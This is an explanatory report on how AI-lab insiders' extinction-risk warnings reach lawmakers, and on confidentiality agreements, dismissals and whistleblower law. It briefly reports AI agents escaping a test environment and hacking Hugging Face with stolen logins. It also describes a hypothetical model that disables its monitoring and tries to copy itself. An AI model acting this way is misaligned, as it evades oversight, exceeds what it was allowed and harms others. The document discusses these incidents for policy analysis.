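# Whistleblowers and Public Warnings from AI Labs: How Insiders' Claims of Existential Risk Reach Political Agendas

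## What insider warnings are and what it means to reach a political agenda

In an insider warning, a current or former employee, contractor or board member of a frontier lab says that artificial intelligence could do enormous harm. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some insiders warn of catastrophic risk, which is large-scale harm short of extinction. Others warn of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Insiders have given these warnings through resignations, open letters, leaks, complaints to regulators and testimony.

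In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action within three days. The makers of AI were telling these members that it might kill everyone while still building it, and almost nobody in a legislature could check the claim.

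Insiders' warnings are hard for outsiders to check because the evidence is inside the labs. Insiders see unreleased models, internal test results and safety decisions before anyone else. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from lab employees, argues that the companies have only weak duties to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Trade secrecy and copyright further limit outside access, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the most important reason to pay more attention to whistleblowers.

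Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists what insiders fear. People could use AI to build biological weapons or mount devastating cyberattacks, and autonomous systems could deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown. The worst case on the list is AI that improves AI faster than humans can follow. That could lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) that its creators cannot control.

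### Four ways to raise an alarm

A worried insider can start by reporting internally to a manager, a safety team or the board, and most large companies have a channel for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture", quoting the company's written promise that employees can report concerns anonymously and without retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. The score rates that promise and doesn't show what happens to employees who use the channel. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and they point out that almost no one could prove otherwise.

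A confidential report to an authority goes outside the company but not to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a hypothetical government body that would receive such reports through a secure and possibly anonymous channel. Lawmakers often want people to report internally first. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), for example, requires member states to encourage this wherever the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. An authority may have the power to demand documents, but voters and most legislators never hear of the matter, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to change the law.

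In a leak, an insider gives a journalist a document or an account, usually on condition of anonymity. The journalist can vet the material and the story reaches the public, but readers have to trust an unnamed source, and the leaker has probably broken a confidentiality agreement.

A public warning is an open statement, under the insider's own name, that AI is dangerous. It may not reveal any secrets. Coxon's post, which he gave up his equity in Anthropic to write, is an example. "Whistleblower" is a slightly awkward word for people like him, because a whistleblower, in the sense used here, discloses non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

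### Facts and judgements

What the insider discloses matters as much as the route. "The company skipped a safety test it had promised to run" is a factual claim that an investigator with access to the test records can settle. "There is a 10% chance that this technology kills everyone" is a judgement, and company records might make it more or less reasonable but would not settle it.

Two American cases show how the law treats the difference. Both depend on a statute protecting federal employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so neither binds a private lab. But several proposals for AI whistleblowers use the same wording.

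In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that her force lacked resources. She said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway outside Washington and that it often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. Her department removed her from her job. An appeals court eventually held that her statement about the parkway was a protected disclosure, which means an employer may not punish someone for making it. After seven years, the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her removal (*Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, 2011).

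Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Department of Energy, lost his case. He had argued for a new satellite instrument to detect nuclear explosions, which his supervisor was thinking of defunding, and he claimed that this lost him a promotion. In *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), the Federal Circuit called the matter a policy dispute. It also saw no error in the board's finding that he had put no figure on the harm or its likelihood, and so had not shown "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The gravity of the harm didn't decide the cases, since losing the ability to detect nuclear explosions is surely graver than thin patrols on a parkway. But Chambers could point to a particular road, a staffing figure and accidents that were already happening.

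British law draws a similar but less sharp distinction. The Employment Tribunal explained in *Mr R Choudhury v London Borough Of Southwark* that a disclosure has to convey facts and not mere allegation, but that the Court of Appeal has warned against treating the two as mutually exclusive. Tribunals ask whether the statement had enough detail to tend to show the wrongdoing or danger.

A warning of extinction looks much more like Standley's than like Chambers's. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes roughly this point, arguing that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues worry less about the existing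 wording, since courts have never required a catastrophe to occur before an employee may speak. These views can be reconciled. An engineer who reports that a particular model escaped its test environment would have a decent case under the existing test, while one who reports only a numerical estimate of the risk probably would not.

Politicians also handle facts and judgements differently. They can follow up on a fact by writing to the company, calling its chief executive to a hearing or demanding the records, but with a judgement they mostly have to decide whether to believe the person. One senior House Democrat told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Probably no document would have changed this lawmaker's mind on the spot. But people can follow a judgement without a technical background, and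 it spreads more easily than a test log.

Coxon's post was a bit of both. Read literally, it reported what his colleagues believe, which outsiders could check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly confirmed it the same week. His reply is good evidence that the belief is sincere. Whether the belief is correct is a separate question, but much of the public argument treated the two as one.

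### What a probability of doom is

Insiders often put their judgement as a number, known in the field as p(doom), the probability that AI leads to disaster. Axios collected several.

| Person | Event | Time span | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | "The risk", not further defined | None given | Up to 20% |
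| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

These four estimates cover different events and time periods. Amodei's includes disasters that people survive. Someone who puts 20% on AI ever causing extinction might put only 5% on its happening by 2036, and would then be less worried about the coming decade than Hubinger is. Other warnings are conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That warning doesn't include an estimate of how likely they are to build it that way.

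A p(doom) is a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% is claiming to be about as confident of disaster as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. The figure isn't a frequency, because there is no series of past civilisations in which to count failures. Nobody can score it afterwards either, as one can score a weather forecaster over hundreds of days. No agreed model produces it, and two people who both say 10% may have quite different disasters in mind.

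The number still matters, because a person who says 10% should want very different laws from a person who says 0.01%. But within a lab, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give a 10% chance of a crash just before takeoff.

Many informed people also think p(doom) estimates are far too high, or that the debate is about the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges one of the two central arguments for existential risk, that capable AI systems would seek power whatever their final goals, and says that policy interest in extinction needs a correspondingly strong argument behind it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) notes that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru has strongly criticised the focus on long-term risk. So a legislator who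 hears a p(doom) learns that a well-placed person is frightened, but still has to ask for that person's reasons.

### How a problem gets onto the agenda

A political agenda is the set of problems that officials pay serious attention to at a given time. The standard account of how problems get there comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government and published his model in 1984. He described three streams that run mostly independently.

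In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem. *Understanding Agenda Setting in State Educational Policy* (Young, Shepley and Song, 2010) lists the usual triggers: indicators of how bad the condition is, complaints about existing policy, and "focusing events" such as disasters or powerful symbols. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and rework, often for years. The politics stream comprises the national mood, the strength of organised interests, and changes of personnel after elections.

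Now and then the streams meet and a policy window opens briefly. Cairney (2018) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that a solution has to exist before the attention arrives, because there is no time to write one afterwards. Policy entrepreneurs are the people who keep a solution ready and promote it when the window opens. Representative Ted Lieu was in this position in September 2026, with a bipartisan bill to require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems.

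Most insiders who warn are better described as "problem brokers", the political scientist Åsa Knaggård's term for people who work to make officials see a problem in a certain way but don't propose a policy. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) discuss the term in *Who Is a Stream?* It fits a resignation post rather well, and it suggests that such a post can do only so much alone, since someone else has to propose the legislation.

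AI can reach the political agenda as one problem but not another. Cairney separates uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, where people can understand the same issue in more than one way. AI is extremely ambiguous. A legislator can see it as a question about jobs, electricity bills, children or human survival, and Congress may be paying attention to the first three but not the last. *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a May 2026 review by Signé, reports a 2024 study by Schiff which found that public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention, but only when the public was discussing economics. Discussion of AI's ethical implications had no such effect. Extinction fits neither category neatly, so the finding doesn't predict how policymakers would respond to public discussion of it, but it is a reason not to assume that a viral warning will put AI on the agenda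 as the problem the warning describes.

Reaching the agenda is also different from getting a decision. Signé describes later work that splits Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal. Party numbers and veto powers matter much more in the decision window. Focusing events don't reliably open even the agenda window. Kingdon's model has critics, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that many of the hundreds of studies using it have defined and measured its terms loosely. The model is therefore safer to use for describing how issues reach the agenda than for predicting whether they will.

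### A ladder from mention to enforcement

The ladder below uses six rungs to describe how far a warning has got in the US Congress. The rungs are coarser than streams but easier to observe.

| Rung | What counts | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official cites the warning or the danger, or promises to act | One official and a few minutes |
| Letter or hearing | An official demands answers in writing, or a committee takes testimony | Staff time; for a hearing, usually the committee chair's consent |
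| Bill | A member formally introduces a text | One sponsor |
| Vote | A committee or chamber votes on the text | Leaders willing to give it time |
| Law | The text takes legal force | Both chambers and the president, or enough votes to override a veto |
| Enforcement | An agency or court applies the law to a company | Money, staff and the will to use them |

The first three rungs take little effort, and a single determined member can reach the first and third alone. The fourth and higher rungs require support from the people who control the legislative calendar. A promise to introduce a bill counts as a mention, the bottom rung, until the bill is introduced. Senator Bernie Sanders made such a promise in September 2026, when he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A bill can also climb high and still fail. California's legislature passed SB 1047,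 a bill aimed largely at catastrophic AI risks, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

The ladder leaves out some government responses that don't require new legislation. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on the dangers of AI when no bill was imminent, and agencies can sometimes enforce an old law against a new danger. The ladder also measures only how far a warning gets, so a bad law ranks as high as a good one.

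### Did the warning cause it?

Suppose an insider warns in September and a senator introduces a bill in October. The warning caused the bill if, without it, the bill would have been weaker, come later, or not come at all. No one can observe what would have happened without the warning, and there are usually several other possible explanations for the bill.

At least three things besides the insiders' warnings could have drawn lawmakers' attention to AI in September 2026. First, the warnings came after AI agents had gone rogue and safety experts had left the labs, as Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) points out, so the same events could have alarmed the insiders and the lawmakers separately. Second, an election was two months away. Third, some of the proposals, including Lieu's, already existed, so members had something to promote. *Setting the AI Agenda* also cites research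 on Britain in which political elites and the leading media shape each other's priorities, so heavy coverage of a warning may partly reflect an interest that politicians already had.

The easiest evidence to find is an official citing the warning by name. This shows that the warning reached them and that they found it useful. It is weaker evidence that the warning changed their mind, since a legislator who has wanted a bill for years will cite any recent event that supports it. A legislator who changes position and gives the warning as the reason is stronger evidence.

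Researchers can also question the participants systematically. Young and colleagues did this for a quite different issue, the rise of reading policy in three American states, interviewing 151 officials, lobbyists, educators and others close to the decisions. In each state, between 63% and 70% of those interviewed mentioned a focusing event, crisis or symbol, while at most 29% mentioned the national mood. They used frequency of mention as a rough guide to importance, but people probably remember a dramatic event more readily than a slow drift in opinion.

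Timing is mainly useful for ruling out causes. A warning can't have caused a bill whose text was finished before the warning was made. Over longer periods, researchers can test whether attention in one place regularly rises before attention in another. Schiff used this approach to conclude that the public led policymakers and not the reverse.

Comparison cases show what happened when a similar warning came without the other factors. Hinton and others had been giving similar odds for years before Coxon's post, and the heads of several labs signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. Since Coxon's message was much the same, the message alone can't explain why Congress reacted as it did in September 2026. The difference may have been the messenger, the recent incidents, or how capable the systems had become, but one comparison isn't enough to tell which.

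Experiments can separate these factors. A researcher shows a warning to one randomly chosen group and not to another, or varies who gives it, and any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from what the researcher changed. Experiments therefore provide the strongest available evidence of cause. But the participants are nearly always members of the public answering a survey, and a warning that influences them may not influence a committee chair.

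## How contracts, equity and dismissals discourage lab employees from speaking

Before warning anyone outside the company, an insider has to work out what they risk by speaking. Some of the risk comes from contracts they signed on joining, some from papers the company hands them when they leave, and the rest from the company's power over their job and shares.

### What an employee risks

Almost every technology company makes its staff sign a confidentiality agreement. AI labs have good reason to, since rivals would pay a lot for their model designs, but the agreements are often very broad. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objects that they let employees take their concerns only to the companies that might be failing to address them. An employee who knows that a lab skipped a safety test usually knows it from confidential records, so the agreement covers the kind of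 fact that an investigator could check. Employees have more freedom to share a judgement, such as that a technology is dangerous, because they can do so without revealing a secret. This may partly explain why so many public warnings contain a probability and few details.

Labs also control what their researchers publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish.

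A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because the signer promises not to criticise the company at all. A former employee who has signed one can't safely call the company reckless, even if the criticism is true and relies on no confidential information.

An employee's equity, meaning their shares or similar stakes in the company, "vests", or becomes their own, after they have worked there for a set time. They can usually then sell it if the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, but at a private lab they mostly can't. Sayidali and colleagues explain that staff at private labs often depend on tender offers, which are occasional share sales that the company controls. A lab could therefore hurt a former employee by leaving them out of the next sale, even if it took none of their equity away.

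A dismissed employee loses their salary and any unvested equity. They also lose access to the evidence, so they can't follow up on their warning.

The field is also small, as the careers described in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* show. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published this letter after OpenAI fired them in October 2026. Korbak had come from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of the safety group Apollo Research. People who move between so few employers will find it hard to overcome a public accusation of mishandling secrets. Outside testers have a similar worry, because their work depends on access that a lab can withdraw.

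### A worked example

Suppose a researcher at a private lab earns $350,000 a year and has $300,000 in savings. She holds vested equity that the company values at $2 million, and another $1 million will vest over the next two years. The $2 million is about what Kokotajlo had at stake, and the other figures are invented.

If she resigns for any reason, she gives up the unvested $1 million, though a new employer may make up some of it. She would lose that money even if she left quietly, so only her losses beyond it result from speaking.

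| How the company responds to her warning | Further loss | Likelihood, in her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | None | 60% |
| It leaves her out of share sales for three years | About $685,000 | 30% |
| It cancels her vested equity | $2 million | 10% |

The middle figure allows for the delay. If she wants a 15% annual return for keeping her money in one private company, then $2 million in three years is worth $2,000,000 ÷ 1.15³ today, or about $1,315,000. Multiplying each loss by its likelihood and adding the results gives an expected loss of about $405,000. That is more than a year's salary, even though she thinks the company will probably do nothing.

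Her expected loss also understates how frightening the choice is, because in the worst outcome she would lose $2 million of the $2.3 million she owns. If the company convinced her that it would never cancel vested equity, her expected loss would fall by half, to about $205,000. The rest comes from the company's control over who may sell, which that promise wouldn't change.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

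In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to her description, which is quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. If employees didn't sign, the company could take back their vested equity, which is pay for work they had already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer whom Business Insider quoted from Vox's coverage, called such a threat "egregious and unusual".

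Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity to stay free to say so. People who did sign couldn't confirm to a reporter that the agreement existed, so it could become public only through someone who had refused to sign it or was willing to break it.

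Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published leaked company papers, including one from April 2023 with his signature. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that other senior executives had also signed such papers. Altman's signature makes it hard to blame the threat on somebody junior, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents.

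OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and it released former staff from the non-disparagement promises they had already made. Newsday attributed the release to outrage on social media. The timing supports this, since the threat to cancel equity had been in the company's papers for at least a year and OpenAI withdrew it within days of the first story.

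That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegal and might keep employees from reporting safety concerns to regulators, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a letter that cited the complaint, which a US senator sent Altman the following month. They went to the SEC because its Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports to it. The senator asked for records of changes to the agreements and of any SEC investigation. Press coverage had already led OpenAI to drop a ban on criticism, but the complaint was about whether employees could talk to the government.

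### Why unenforceable agreements still silence people

OpenAI says it never carried out its threat, and a court might well have blocked it. The threat could still have discouraged employees from speaking. In March 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage people from reporting even when they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues, citing the report, explain that employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

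In the worked example, the 10% chance of cancellation is the researcher's own estimate. A judge might put the chance at zero, but that helps her only if she knows it before she decides. She would need a lawyer to find out, and if her agreement forbids her even to mention it, she is less likely to consult one or to compare notes with colleagues. Even if she were sure of winning in court, she might not want to spend years being sued by a company with far more money. The company could also leave her out of a share sale without a judge's permission.

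A company risks little by including an unenforceable clause in a contract unless regulators punish companies for including it. Sayidali and colleagues think companies keep writing these clauses because they work. Their effect is hard to measure because people who decide to stay quiet leave no record of what they would have said.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former lab employees published their open letter on 4 June 2024, less than a month after the Vox story. Eleven came from OpenAI and two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if current staff feared retaliation. Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, although the company had by then released former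 staff from their non-disparagement agreements, so they evidently had other reasons for caution.

The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that special corporate structures can't be relied on to change this. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity, and nobody had yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

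1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies or with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
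4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is more modest than it looks. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it first.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories called the company reckless but gave few details. The objection is fair, though the details were presumably confidential, and the letter was about confidentiality. The letter is therefore decent evidence that employees felt gagged, but rather weak evidence of how dangerous the labs' work was. It did get noticed in Congress, and Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited newspaper coverage of the insiders' warnings when they wrote to Altman.

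OpenAI had granted much of the first request before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that change. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on how employees can raise concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling increasingly capable models) not to use non-disparagement obligations to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft has also made the written promise described earlier.

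Publishing such a policy lets outsiders hold a company to it, but in most cases the employer still receives the reports and decides what to do. OpenAI's code of conduct requires its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels. A letter to OpenAI published by Senator Schatz's office asks whether the company follows these practices itself and to whom its channels report.

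The labs have conceded least on the fourth request, that they tolerate some disclosure of secrets. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 were over a similar kind of disclosure.

### The dismissals of 2026

KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the executive OpenAI fired in January 2026 had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". In the week the story came out, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans and explained why in a *New York Times* essay. Unlike the executive, who had to begin by answering an accusation, the researcher could choose when to speak and make her own case.

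The October dismissals followed a security breach. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit.

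On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages. It dismissed all three on 1 October.

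OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and called this a breach of trust. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and didn't connect them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, but it gave no specifics.

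Each researcher described a different reason. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, said he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

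Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case, which had little to do with outsiders, was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the joint letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. By the letter's account, she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of The Information's story and said the story had undermined their own work on monitoring.

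The two sides may disagree more about what the rules were than about what happened. Korbak and colleagues don't deny extensive contact with outsiders, but they say it was part of their jobs and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Someone at OpenAI could also have disagreed with Balesni about which details were sensitive. The company had some reason to be nervous, since the authorities had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence. A leaker would use them, but so do many people who care about privacy, and the missing messages might have cleared the researchers.

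The case is worrying for other employees because OpenAI itself had invited METR in, whereas an insider who leaks to a newspaper knows they are breaking a rule. If Korbak's account is right, an employee can lose their job over how they talked to an auditor the company chose. The researchers said the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify cutting back METR's access. They asked the company to keep a promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They also asked for clear written rules on working with outside safety groups, which would be useful whichever side is right about what happened in October.

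### Why retaliation is hard to prove

To prove retaliation, an employee generally has to show that the company punished them because of what they disclosed. That means showing what the company would have done if they had kept quiet. The company holds most of the evidence, and managers who want to get rid of a critic are unlikely to write down the reason.

When safety staff are dismissed soon after a complaint, the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because raising concerns is their job and almost any dismissal will come within weeks of one. Companies have a similar problem when they dismiss someone for breaking rules on information. If those rules are broad or still changing, a manager can find a violation by nearly anyone who works with outsiders, so people outside the company will suspect a pretext.

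A dismissal can also have several plausible motives. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner disputed this and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* also describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to oust Altman. The public facts are consistent with OpenAI firing Aschenbrenner for the document, for his views on safety or for his alliance with Sutskever.

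The best evidence of retaliation is usually how a company treated other employees who did the same thing. If OpenAI employees who had never criticised the company's safety work also used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the October firings would look like retaliation. If OpenAI had fired them too, its account would be much more believable. Only OpenAI has the personnel records needed to make this comparison.

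The October researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. That is their defence against the charge of leaking, but it may also make it harder for them to claim the protection whistleblowers get for disclosing something. They would probably have to rely on concerns they raised inside the company.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the three researchers. They called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they sent the company 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns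 or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. An answer would supply some of the missing comparison with other cases.

The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report about two other OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face breach, they had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI punished either employee, but employees who expect that reply have less reason to risk speaking up. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI also left those warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The lawmakers gave the company until 13 November to answer the new letter, but a letter from individual members, unlike a subpoena, doesn't oblige it to answer.

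## Which disclosures the law protects today

A lab that punishes an employee for a warning may be breaking the law, depending on where she works, what she believes and whom she told. In most American states, it also depends on whether she reported a violation of the law, and much of what frightens AI researchers is legal.

A hypothetical safety researcher has been testing a model that her lab will release in six weeks. In 12 of 400 trials designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model switched off its monitoring and tried to copy itself to another machine. She believes it could escape the company's control. It hasn't done so yet, and nobody has broken a law. She could tell her manager, a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public on social media, and her legal position would differ in each case.

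### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Instead, Congress has passed laws that protect particular kinds of reports, often after a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws generally do not cover warnings about AI safety. The best-known ones exist to protect investors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud, protects employees of companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but generally not those of a privately held lab. An employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds or a breach of the SEC's rules. She may report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the Labor Department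 and may win back her job and lost pay. The act doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so two Boeing auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls lost their case in 2011.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible breaches of securities law to the SEC. It applies to private companies as well, since they sell shares to investors. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can get her job back with double back pay, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank doesn't protect an employee who has reported only inside the company.

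Neither act would help the researcher as things stand. Either might if the lab had assured investors that its models couldn't evade monitoring, because her results would then be evidence that it had misled them. In that case the law would protect her for exposing a false statement, largely regardless of the danger to the public.

Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under Dodd-Frank, applies earlier than the other federal protections because a confidentiality agreement can itself violate it. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce such an agreement. In its first case under the rule, against the contractor KBR in 2015, the SEC said it knew of no employee whom the company's wording had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought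 a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on this rule. Unenforceable contracts still frighten people out of speaking, and the rule addresses that problem only for disclosures to the SEC. A company can usually comply by adding a sentence that lets staff talk to the SEC, while still forbidding them to talk to a newspaper.

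The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 puts far fewer limits on what people may report and to whom, but it covers only federal employees. They may disclose a danger that breaks no law, and they may tell the press as long as the information isn't classified and no statute specifically prohibits its release. This is why Teresa Chambers could win after speaking to the *Washington Post*. A government scientist who tests AI models could use the act, but the researcher in the example couldn't, even if she knew the same facts.

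A less familiar federal law may narrow that gap. It protects employees of companies that hold federal contracts or grants if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and several labs have sold services to the US government. The law covers reports to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, an inspector general, certain other officials or a member of Congress, but not to the press. An employee who faces retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, and the agency can order the company to reinstate her. The law doesn't expressly require the danger to relate to the contract, but a lab would surely argue that it should. Until a court decides, an employee who relies on this law would be taking a real risk.

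### What "substantial and specific danger" means

The phrase, or a close variant, appears in both of those federal statutes and in the laws of New York, California and Connecticut. None of these laws sets a numerical threshold for it. In Chambers's case the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears these disputes, considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The employee can be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably have reached her conclusion.

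The researcher does fairly well on this test. She has a particular model, a failure rate of 3% and a release date six weeks away. But her evidence doesn't connect the escape to any harm, because a program copying itself to another machine doesn't by itself injure anyone. She would want to add what the model could do after escaping, such as break into hospital networks, and how she knows this.

Standley's case suggests that an employee who reports only a probability of extinction has much weaker legal protection. She would be better protected if she reported the nearest concrete thing that worries her. Courts in New York and California don't have to follow the Federal Circuit when they interpret their own statutes, but they would probably consider its reasoning.

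### California's SB 53

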